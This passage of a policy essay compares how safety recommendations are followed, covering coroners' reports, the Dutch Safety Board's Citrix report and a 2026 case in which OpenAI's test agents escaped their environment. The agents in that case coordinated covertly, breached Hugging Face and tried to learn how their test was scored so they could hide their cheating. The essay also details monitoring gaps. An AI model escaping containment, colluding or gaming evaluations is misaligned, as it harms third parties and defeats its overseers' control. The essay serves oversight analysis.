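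A follow-up body would also be cheaper to run than it would once have been. Coroners' reports are hard to search, and many exist online only as scanned pages, so researchers used to spend months reading them. Osian, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Automating thematic review of prevention of future deaths reports*, used a language model to search 4,730 reports for cases in which a child had died by suicide. It found 73 in five and a half minutes. The Office for National Statistics had found 37 by hand, in reports covering a slightly shorter period. Three psychiatrists checked a sample and agreed with the model on 97% of the reports. Software like this could show when coroners have repeatedly raised the same concern, but someone would still have to visit a hospital to learn whether it had made the changes it promised.

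Health investigators have had similar trouble with recommendations that are more specific than a coroner's. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates risks to patients in England, and the recipients of its recommendations must also by law reply. Its September 2024 report, *Recommendations but no action*, found that so many organizations were sending recommendations to the health service, often overlapping ones, that hospitals struggled to decide which to carry out first, and that the senders seldom worked out what the changes would cost. A national follow-up body could help by merging duplicates and dropping weak requests, but it would add to the problem if it only sent more reminders.

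The government sets up public inquiries after major disasters and scandals. An inquiry closes once it has reported, so it has no permanent staff to pursue its recommendations. In September 2024 a House of Lords committee proposed that Parliament create a permanent committee to monitor these recommendations. The government left that decision to Parliament. In February 2025 the government responded to the inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in 2017. It promised a public online record of recommendations made by inquiries since 2024 and of its progress on each. Parliament and bereaved families can use the record to check that progress, but the government writes the entries itself, and the record does not cover coroners' reports.

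## The Dutch Safety Board and a foreign software maker

In the Netherlands, as in England and Wales, a private company that receives a safety recommendation has a legal duty to answer it. The Dutch Safety Board (Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid) can investigate accidents in almost any sector, so it often has no single regulator to write to. In December 2021 it reported on a security flaw in software from Citrix, an American company. Few laws required software makers to build secure products, so the board addressed its recommendations to software makers in general, Dutch ministers, organizations that use software, and two members of the European Commission.

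### A board for almost every sector

The board replaced a transport safety board in 2005. Its founding statute, Staatsblad's *Rijkswet Onderzoeksraad voor veiligheid* (2004), lets it investigate events that kill or injure people, damage property or the environment, or create a danger of such harm. The main exceptions are riots, police action to keep order, and military operations in wartime. In 2025 the board published a report on the safety of migrant workers and began a study of collisions with bridges and locks, according to the Dutch Safety Board's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

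The Dutch Safety Board's *For Safety* (2023) explains that the board's investigators can enter buildings and take away documents and data, and that Dutch law obliges everyone to cooperate with them. The American Cyber Safety Review Board had no such powers. But the Dutch board's powers come from Dutch law, and much of the evidence about how an American company writes its software is likely to be in the United States.

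The statute also keeps documents written by the board out of evidence in civil, criminal and disciplinary cases, so a Dutch victim can't use a recommendation in court to show that a company had been warned.

### A reply, then a minister's decision

Public bodies have six months to answer a recommendation and can take two three-month extensions if they give reasons. Private parties originally had a year. The board grades the replies only when it has all of them, so one slow company could delay its assessment of a minister's reply, as Van Dam (2020) argued in *Gewijzigd amendement van het lid Van Dam*. Parliament agreed to give both groups the same deadline. *Besluit van de 18de november 2020, tot afkondiging van de Rijkswet* (Publicatieblad van Curaçao, 2020) contains the change, which took effect on January 1, 2021 (Staatsblad, 2020). For recommendations under the EU's civil aviation rules,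 the limit is 90 days, with no extension.

A private party sends its answer to the minister responsible for the subject, with a copy to the board. The minister then has a year to decide whether further measures are necessary, and must tell both the board and the private party. So even in a field without a regulator, someone in government has to consider the recommendation, although the minister can decide to do nothing. English coroners' reports have no equivalent of this ministerial review.

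A private party that never answers commits a minor offense and risks a fine of up to roughly €5,000. That amount is trivial for a multinational, and the Dutch authorities might struggle to collect it from a company with no office in the country. The statute sets no fine for a public body that never answers.

Sometimes a company that should respond to a recommendation no longer exists and cannot be fined. After an accident involving solid propellant, the Dutch Safety Board wrote to two companies, Lecea and Lloyd's Register Marine Deutschland. Lloyd's Register answered twice, but Lecea did not respond to several emails and phone calls. Shortly before publishing its account of the replies in April 2026, the board found signs that Lecea no longer existed (Dutch Safety Board, 2026).

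### How many recommendations addressees follow

For each investigation report, the board publishes a memorandum that assesses the replies. It issued 26 of these in 2023, according to Security Management's *Jaarverslag Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid betrokken en met impact*. The annual report for 2025 describes five memoranda, covering 16 recommendations:

| Board's assessment | Recommendations | Example |
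|---|---|---|
| Followed | 3 | Watertaxi Rotterdam reduced distractions for its skippers |
| Partly followed, or "partially adequate" | 8 | Schiphol airport declined to restrict a runway but improved the guidance for landing pilots |
| Not followed, not yet followed, or "not adequate" | 5 | ProRail, which manages the railways, did not commit to shielding whole worksites from trains |

The addressees had fully followed 19% of these recommendations, or 69% including those followed in part. The board chose which memoranda to highlight, so neither figure is a reliable overall rate.

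*Reacties op de aanbevelingen van onderzoek naar 18 transportongevallen en themastudies*, a broader study by the Dutch public safety institute NIPV, examines responses to the recommendations of 18 transport investigations and thematic studies. It covers only transport and predates the new deadlines, so it is a poor guide to how software companies behave.

Official evaluations cover the board's work as a whole. In February 2013, the justice minister set up a committee, the Evaluatiecommissie Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid, to report on the board's effectiveness and efficiency. The consultancy AEF evaluated the years 2019 to 2023 by studying documents and data and interviewing people inside and outside the board. It found that recipients took the investigations seriously, though they could do so without carrying out the recommendations.

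Earlier evaluators had asked the board to monitor its recommendations more systematically. The board replied that monitoring was mainly the responsibility of those who received the recommendations, and that ministers also had a role in it, according to a paper of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

The board can open a new investigation into whether recipients have carried out its recommendations. It first did so after a shell dredger, the *Frisia*, capsized in 2010 and all three crew members died. The Dutch Safety Board's *Follow-up on the recommendations from the report "Capsizing Frisia"* explains that the written replies to its eight recommendations had not convinced the board that such an accident was now unlikely. A new investigation is a stronger check than grading written replies, but it takes investigators away from new accidents.

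### The Citrix flaw

On December 17, 2019, Citrix disclosed a flaw in software that let many employees log in to their employers' networks remotely, and offered temporary protective measures but no permanent fix. Attackers broke into several Dutch organizations within weeks, and on January 17 the Dutch government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised Dutch users to switch off their Citrix servers.

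The Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid's *Kwetsbaar door software* ("Vulnerable through software", 2021) describes how warnings failed to reach many of the people who needed them. Citrix tried to contact its customers directly but did not have contact details for all of them. Its public instructions also helped attackers work out what the flaw was. Citrix and a group of volunteer security researchers told the NCSC which Dutch organizations were still exposed, expecting the agency to warn them. But the NCSC warned only central government and providers of vital services, because it believed it had no legal mandate to warn anyone else. More than 500 servers were still relatively easy to enter when the attacks began in January 2020, and attackers still had access to at least 25 in July.

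The board made seven recommendations. Rijksoverheid's *Beleidsreactie OVV Rapport 'Kwetsbaar door software'* (2022), the Dutch government's formal reply, lists them all:

| Addressee | What the board asked for |
|---|---|
| Software makers jointly | Develop good practices for safer software and commit to them in contracts with customers |
| Software makers jointly | Warn and help all customers as quickly as possible when a flaw appears |
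| The European commissioners for the internal market and for digital policy | Make an EU regulation that sets out manufacturers' responsibility and lets buyers see how they meet it, and make them liable for the consequences of flaws |
| The Dutch cabinet and organizations that use software | Make sure that all potential victims of cyberattacks get a quick warning, whether or not they asked for one |
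| The state secretary for the interior and the minister of economic affairs | Encourage organizations and consumers to set security requirements together and enforce them on software makers, with government taking the lead |
| The Dutch cabinet | Create a legal basis for managing the government's own digital security, modeled on the law that governs public spending |
| The Dutch cabinet | Require all organizations to account in a uniform way for how they manage digital risks |

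The report came out on December 16, 2021, and the first replies were due six months later, around mid-June. The Chamber of Commerce answered early, on March 21, by sending the board a copy of its reply to the minister of economic affairs (Prins, 2022, *KVK reactie op aanbevelingen uit het rapport 'Kwetsbaar door software'*). Three other letters arrived in the last week before the deadline, which suggests that it prompted them. The employers' federations replied on June 10 (VNO-NCW, 2022, *Reactie OvV onderzoek Citrix*), the justice minister asked for more time on June 15 (Rijksoverheid, 2022, *Brief inzake het verzoek tot uitstel van de reactie op het rapport*), and the software industry's association replied on June 16. The cabinet answered on October 10, nearly ten months after the report but within the longest period the law allows.

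Parliament got a first response sooner. Kathmann, a Labor MP, sent questions to three members of the government four days after the report appeared (Kathmann, Yeşilgöz-Zegerius and colleagues, 2022, *Vragen van lid Kathmann (PvdA) aan de Ministers van Justitie en Veiligheid*). The three answered at the end of January.

### Who answers for software makers

The Dutch Safety Board addressed two recommendations to "software makers jointly", so no single organization was the recipient. The Cyber Safety Review Board had been in the same position with Log4j.

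BSA, an association of business software companies, came closest to speaking for the manufacturers. In its letter, BSA (2022) supported the board's overall aim of improving digital security and pointed out that Citrix had not been a member during the incidents or the investigation. BSA could circulate good practices among its members, but it could not write the commitment into their contracts, as the board had asked manufacturers to do, because an association does not sign those contracts.

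The board had made recommendations to parties abroad before. After a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, it made eleven recommendations on how the world's airlines and governments should handle the risks of flying over conflict zones. Follow-up was slow, as the board acknowledged in the title of its later update, *Following up the recommendations in the MH17 report takes time*. In the Citrix case, the Dutch government told parliament that the manufacturers and the European Commission were primarily responsible for acting on the recommendations addressed to them. It had raised those recommendations with the Commission and promised to encourage progress.

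### Warning the users

A national government can warn a foreign manufacturer's customers without the manufacturer's permission, so the cabinet could act on its own. It largely agreed with the board on this point. In April 2022 it had introduced a bill to let the NCSC share threat information with many more organizations, directly or through intermediaries. The lower house passed the bill on October 4, six days before the cabinet sent its reply.

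Some of this work had begun before the board reported. The previous cabinet had reviewed the legal obstacles to sharing information in 2021. That summer another agency, the Digital Trust Center, started warning individual companies outside the vital sectors about serious threats. Businesses, tired of waiting for the government, announced their own warning system in September 2021. The board's report probably added urgency to this work.

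The cabinet also admitted that it still could not warn every potential victim. A list of vulnerable or hacked systems can contain personal data, and the rules for using it depend on whether it comes from a criminal investigation. The government promised to study further how to notify potential victims lawfully.

Even a timely warning may not be enough to protect users. In July 2025 the Dutch public prosecution service disconnected its systems from the internet because of a new Citrix flaw. DutchNews.nl (2025) reported that the NCSC had issued warnings in June and early July. The justice ministry said the service had installed the updates Citrix recommended, but these had not fully removed the flaw. The prosecution service is a government body, a group the NCSC already warned in 2020, so the incident does not test the wider warning system. But it supports the board's argument that users cannot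 make up for insecure software by updating it quickly.

### Buying together

Individual Citrix customers had little influence over the company. Many didn't know which security requirements to set, or couldn't check whether a supplier met them. Together they were a large market, since 80% of central government organizations and two thirds of municipalities and provinces used the Citrix software. The Dutch Safety Board therefore wanted buyers to agree on requirements and enforce them collectively. Its report *Fundamental intervention is needed to ensure Dutch digital safety and security* adds that cooperation would let them share their limited expertise.

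In response to this recommendation, the minister of economic affairs commissioned the accounting firm PwC to study what buyers and suppliers agree about cybersecurity in their contracts. The minister sent the results to parliament in April 2024, along with plans to help both sides write clearer terms (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2024)). Clearer terms help customers who can insist on them, but they do not provide the bargaining power that the board hoped buyers would gain by acting together. A supplier with customers worldwide can still refuse the terms that a single Dutch hospital asks for.

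### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU can set conditions for selling a product to about 450 million people, wherever the manufacturer is based. Its Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in October 2024, sets such conditions for most software and connected devices. Under the act, manufacturers must design products securely, fix vulnerabilities during a support period that is normally at least five years, and tell buyers when that period will end. The EU's powers over AI models come from a different law.

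The duties apply in stages under Article 71 of the Act. The rules for the organizations that check products have applied since June 11, 2026. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to inform affected users of vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and report them to the authorities, with a first warning within 24 hours. These reporting duties also cover products already on the market. The remaining duties, including secure design, apply from December 11, 2027, six years after the board's report.

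The Act turns much of what the board asked for into law. The duty to inform users closely resembles the board's non-binding request that software makers warn their customers. But the board did not start the process, as Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had announced the Act in September 2021, three months before the report. The board knew that work had begun, because its recommendation asked the commissioners to make sure that "your initiatives" led to a regulation. Some politicians also supported the Act for another reason. When Dutch MPs discussed the proposal in 2022, VVD members welcomed it as a way to make smart devices safer (Tweede Kamer, 2022).

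The board is more likely to have influenced the Dutch negotiating position. In its reply, the cabinet called the board's recommendations "important input" for the national cybersecurity strategy and said the Netherlands wanted manufacturers to have a legal duty of care throughout a product's life. A year later the government reported that, on Dutch initiative, EU member states had included such a duty in their joint position for the negotiations (Rijksoverheid's *Voortgang Nederlandse Cybersecurity Strategie* (2023)). Dutch officials might have pressed for it without the report, and the final Act limited the duty to a support period based on how long people are likely to use the product. Still, this is the clearest path from the board's finding to a rule that binds foreign manufacturers.

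The board's request on liability had less success. The Cyber Resilience Act does not give victims a right to compensation. A separate EU product liability directive covers software, but only products that go on sale after December 9, 2026, and only harm to individuals. A municipality or hospital that loses money because of another flaw like the one in Citrix's software could not use the directive to claim against the manufacturer.

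## The investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face intrusion

The outsiders who investigated OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 did so at the company's invitation and agreed with it in advance which questions they would answer. The Dutch Safety Board, by contrast, could investigate the flaw in Citrix's software without the company's permission.

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves, when they got out of a test environment designed to keep them off the internet. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and obtained some private data.

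OpenAI took about a week to find out that its own agents were responsible for the intrusion. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data were affected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI traced the intrusion to its agents on July 20 and announced this publicly on July 21.

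OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security alert led responders to similar messages during an evaluation, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. The company disclosed both episodes in a technical report on August 26, the day the outside investigators published their own report.

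### An investigation by invitation

The investigators came from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In late July METR had called on AI companies to log serious incidents involving agents and to investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. It had already documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

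At OpenAI, METR got only part of what it had said such an investigation needs:

| What METR wanted from an outside investigation | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | No access to the internal model behind most of the attack |
| Complete transcripts of what the agents did | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from July 7 to 13 |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations that OpenAI arranged |
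| Searches of the training data for similar behavior | Earlier incidents in training were out of scope |
| A judgment on whether the planned fixes address the causes | Out of scope |

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two investigators from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, rather than the two days originally planned. In their first private report, they questioned how OpenAI had put the data together, and the company invited them back. In their second, they noted that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them again and supplied a fuller set of transcripts. The company responded within days when the investigators pointed out a specific deficiency, though the deficiency was in the evidence rather than in OpenAI's safety measures.

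The agreement set seven questions, including what the agents did, how they worked together and why they joined the attack. OpenAI set the period to be investigated as June 26 to July 13. That left out the warning in May and the six days after July 13 in which agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyze the transcripts.

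OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI made no other redactions important to the conclusions. This statement is a useful safeguard because it would have let METR signal a serious cut without revealing its contents.

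### Findings without recommendations

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They also found that the attack's main purpose was to learn how the test was scored, so that the agents could disguise their cheating. Press reports had described it as an attempt to steal the test answers, but by the time of the attack the agents already had a way to produce them.

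This matters for prevention, because a company that thought the agents were after the answers might only guard the answers better. But the investigators did not say what OpenAI should do about it. METR describes its report as having three parts, none of which is a list of recommendations: the main findings, the investigation's process and limits, and the answers to the seven questions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the investigator from Redwood, lists the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its planned fixes among the subjects that the agreement excluded.

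The closest thing to a recommendation was METR's call in July for independent investigations. METR addressed it to AI companies in general and set no deadline, so it resembles the Dutch board's requests to "software makers jointly" more than a numbered NTSB letter to the FAA.

Most of the remedies that the public can follow are OpenAI's own. The company published a plan of action in its technical report, and CrowdStrike, a security firm it had hired, helped it identify improvements. OpenAI says that an internal group of safety leaders and a committee of its foundation's board have reviewed the work. Unlike the recipient of an NTSB recommendation, OpenAI wrote the recommendations itself and decides when it has carried them out.

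A company's plan for itself also leaves out what other people should change. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises written by outside researchers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises before the incident, and 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. METR found that some exercises were impossible by mistake, and that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually stuck on impossible exercises.

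An investigation board could have asked ExploitGym's creators to find and label the impossible exercises, and could have warned other developers who use it about them. In its plan, OpenAI promises to train its own models to cope better with such tasks, but it does not ask ExploitGym's creators or other companies to do anything.

### How independent was it?

Many readers thought OpenAI had kept too much control. In the LessWrong forum discussion of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, one commenter called the team too small and the scope too narrow. Another argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, because the company could edit it and refuse to invite the same people next time. That commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the NTSB, by law if necessary. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models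 reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) called the details of the incident "scary" but the limits of the investigation "terrifying".

OpenAI had shut down and encrypted the internal model behind most of the attack, and told METR that its own researchers could not use it either. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from testing what the model would have done in slightly different circumstances, which is one of the things METR had said an investigation should establish.

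The investigators also had far more material than three people could read, so they relied heavily on AI to analyze it. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a small part in the attack. In one case, the AI's summary failed to make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively, and a second AI used to check it suggested that the first might have been too harsh. METR found no specific evidence that either had played down the behavior on purpose, but relying so heavily on AI was a weakness that more time and more people would have reduced.

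METR wrote that, while drafting its report and negotiating redactions, it was aware that it might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of its "judgment calls". It still stands by its conclusions. Microsoft's president had given Congress a similar warning after the Cyber Safety Review Board's report. Investigators who need an invitation have to worry about this more than the NTSB does, because the NTSB can issue subpoenas.

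Defenders of the investigation argue that limited access was better than none. One commenter pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice. Another thought the result "much better than just having a first party report" and hoped later investigations would go further. METR itself called the exercise an excellent precedent.

Comparing the two reports supports that reply. OpenAI's report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning and includes none of its employees' reasoning, as Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*. A blog post that OpenAI published the same day does quote some of the models' reasoning. METR's outside report gives much more of the evidence, including evidence on motive. It was valuable as an account of what the agents did, but it is little help in judging whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

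### Grading OpenAI's commitments

Anyone can apply the NTSB's status grades to the commitments OpenAI made in August. The five in the table come from the technical report and two blog posts, the one quoted above and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Most of the later evidence comes from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18.

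The grades assume that OpenAI's statements are accurate. The NTSB similarly accepted carmakers' descriptions of their own driver-monitoring systems. The last column marks what outsiders cannot verify from public evidence.

| Commitment in August | Public evidence by December | Grade | What outsiders cannot verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor all training by trial and error, and all evaluations, in which the most capable models use tools | OpenAI says it monitors all internal uses involving tools | Closed—Acceptable Action | Whether coverage is complete, and how much the monitors miss |
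| Isolate risky work so that a single failure does not give a model access to the internet | A research model gained limited internet access in September. OpenAI says frontier training now has no live access | Open—Acceptable Response | Whether the new barriers hold |
| Build a tool that can halt evaluations quickly | OpenAI says a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order | Closed—Acceptable Action | The speed, and whether the system reaches every job |
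| Settle who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 | Open—Acceptable Response | Who made the decision, and how quickly |
| Train models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken or impossible | OpenAI said in August that it was expanding this training | Open—Acceptable Response | How models behave before release |

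The case for closing the commitment on monitoring is fairly strong. In August OpenAI required monitors that examine a model's reasoning and actions in training and evaluations. By November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the monitors covered all internal uses involving tools, which is broader than the original promise.

OpenAI also says that if its new monitors had been running in July, they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had already used what it learned from investigating the incident to make its monitoring better at recognizing this kind of behavior, so the result may be a poor guide to how the monitors would handle something new. OpenAI also estimated in August that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.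 A company under pressure to save money could reduce the coverage, and outsiders might not find out.

The commitment on isolation is harder to grade. The model that gained internet access in September did so less than a month after OpenAI described its stronger barriers, so the barriers either did not yet cover that work or failed. "Open—Acceptable Response" seems fairer than the "unacceptable" a strict grader might give, because OpenAI stopped the work, then tightened the restrictions, and had warned in August that some workloads still needed upgrades. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026)), so even full compliance might not be enough.

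Responders need both the halting tool and the authority to use it. The 35 seconds are counted from the order to halt, and in June the responders never gave that order. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June alert was not false, so this rule would have called for a pause if the system had ranked it among the most severe.

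The September pause shows that OpenAI will stop important work when it is worried enough. Before closing the commitment on authority, though, a board would want to read the rules on who decides and the records of some real alerts. In August, OpenAI was still writing those rules and reviewing why the people who responded in July did not know what another team had seen in May.

Of the five commitments, outsiders can partly test only the one on broken tasks, by giving a released model an impossible task and seeing whether it stops. But they can't run this test on the model that did most of the damage in July, because it was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

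Under the NTSB's formula, OpenAI's acceptance rate for these five commitments is 100%, although it has finished only two (40%). The acceptance rate means little because OpenAI wrote the commitments itself and could leave out anything it would refuse to do. None of the five had a completion date, so none can be counted as overdue.

### Assessors inside the companies

Nobody has published an independent grade for each item in OpenAI's plan, but METR and other assessors have gained longer access to the companies since August.

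On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the bank examiners who work inside large banks. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements for four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) explains that each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but that OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessor to delay publication.

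These assessors could do some of what a board does when it tracks a recommendation. For example, an assessor that examined OpenAI's monitoring in November and again a year later could report whether the coverage had shrunk. But the companies still agree to the scope and control the redactions, and the assessors have access only because the companies chose to grant it. An investigation board with legal powers would not need their permission.

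METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report shows that an assessor with this kind of access can publish unwelcome findings. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

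METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers could therefore tell that there was a problem, but they couldn't judge how serious it was or check later whether Anthropic had dealt with it.

METR's call for routine investigations has also had some response. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for the safety documentation that the company thinks should be required before a developer continues a major training run. They include a section on investigating incidents in which models misbehave. OpenAI describes the guidelines as initial and expects them to change, so they are not yet the system of independent investigations that METR wanted.

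### What publicity obtained

Publicity probably made OpenAI explain more than it otherwise would have. Two days after the company admitted responsibility, its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident. The following day, as AI executives called for details, OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

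Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, then made specific requests, which the investigators did not. He asked OpenAI for "radical transparency", including details of the attack for others in the industry to study, and for $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defenses, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI's technical report, a month later, partly met the request for details.

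Forlini noted that the 37-page report is less technical than the account Hugging Face had published in July, and that it omits the instructions OpenAI's researchers gave the agents. Those instructions could help other developers avoid repeating the mistake. OpenAI had said on July 24 that it was working with external advisers, so public pressure was not the only reason for the review.

Members of the British Parliament have since tried to get more information from the companies. In September, one committee wrote to the minister for AI to ask about the escape of OpenAI's agents (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In October, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened a long-term inquiry into AI. Its members first heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic,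 Meta and Google DeepMind (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's November report, lists gaps in how Britain regulates AI. They include the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims, compulsory incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous activity. OpenAI's August commitments touch on all three, but they are voluntary.

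On November 27 the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, publicly asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of a METR report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, a separate matter from the Hugging Face incident. After studying the company for 11 weeks, METR estimated in the published version that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks at about 1.9 times their pace from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. Byrne gave Anthropic a week to hand over the full report or explain each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

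Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. Writing for the company, White (2026) said in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

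The argument has some force, since publishing methods that speed up AI research could worsen the problem that worries the committee. But that is a reason not to publish the document, and the committee can read it without publishing it. Byrne made this point in a reply the same day, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. If Anthropic agrees, the committee's members can judge the redactions themselves, but everyone else will still depend on what the members can say about them.

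## Who could act on an AI board's findings today

The outsiders who examined OpenAI's agents made no recommendations, so nobody had to decide where to send them. Suppose that an AI investigation board existed, and that after an AI agent escaped from a test it made three recommendations:

- The developer that ran the test should monitor all its internal test runs.
- All frontier developers should report near misses, meaning events that could have become incidents but did not.
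- Regulators and manufacturers should check the AI in medical devices and cars for the same fault.

American regulators could order most of the checks on devices and cars. States could require near-miss reports, but probably only by changing their laws. No American agency could simply order the developer to monitor its tests, though the European Commission might be able to.

| Body | What it can order | Main limit |
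|---|---|---|
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The recall of a medical device that would probably cause death or serious harm | No power over a general-purpose model that nobody sells for medical use |
| NHTSA | Crash reports, answers to questions, and recalls of cars with safety defects | No power over a model outside a vehicle |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Documents and testimony, and changes in conduct once it has shown that a practice is unfair or deceptive | Cannot prescribe safety measures in advance |
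| State attorneys general | Nothing directly, but they can sue under consumer law and state AI laws | Cannot choose what goes into a developer's safety plan |
| NIST | Nothing | Writes voluntary guidance |
| Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force | Nothing | Has no powers of its own in law |
| European Commission | Information, access to models, safety measures, and withdrawal of a model from the EU market | May not reach tests of models that are not yet on the market |

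### Monitoring one developer's tests

The board would write to the developer first, and the developer might well agree. OpenAI promised similar monitoring after the Hugging Face intrusion, although no regulator had ordered it. If the developer refused, the board would struggle to find an agency that could overrule it.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to a 2026 Congressional Black Caucus Foundation briefing of the same title, the order sets up a voluntary framework for working with frontier developers and rules out compulsory licensing or approval before release. The order assigns its section on frontier models to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, none of which regulates AI developers.

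Trump has asked more of the companies since then, after a series of break-ins by AI agents, but he has not tried to compel them. On September 29, he and the heads of leading developers agreed on standards that include independent audits and protections against models getting into systems without permission, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The accord is voluntary, though Trump calls it "morally binding".

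A few days later Trump announced the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, would head it. The task force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

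In December the White House published deadlines for the six companies that had signed the accord: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By December 31 each is supposed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

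These promises overlap with the board's recommendation, but a team that monitors "model safety" could still leave some test runs unwatched. An auditor could find out whether it had, if the auditor's contract with the developer covered the question. If the developer refused the recommendation altogether, the task force could criticize it publicly, and task force members could use their own agencies' powers.

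The FTC has the most relevant powers because it can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries. It has begun an industry-wide investigation of AI's dangers to consumers and plans to seek information and testimony from executives at leading developers, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that consumer protection law also makes companies responsible for what their autonomous agents do.

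But the FTC would have trouble proving that unmonitored testing is unfair. It has to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. An agent that breaks into another company's servers may not injure many consumers. Ferguson argued for a strict reading of this standard two years ago, in his dissent from a settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews.

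Deception would be easier to prove. If a developer falsely told its customers that it monitored every test run, the FTC could bring a case over that statement. A settlement could require monitoring and outside assessments for years, with fines for any breach. So a developer that publicly accepts the recommendation and then neglects it takes a bigger legal risk than one that refuses it.

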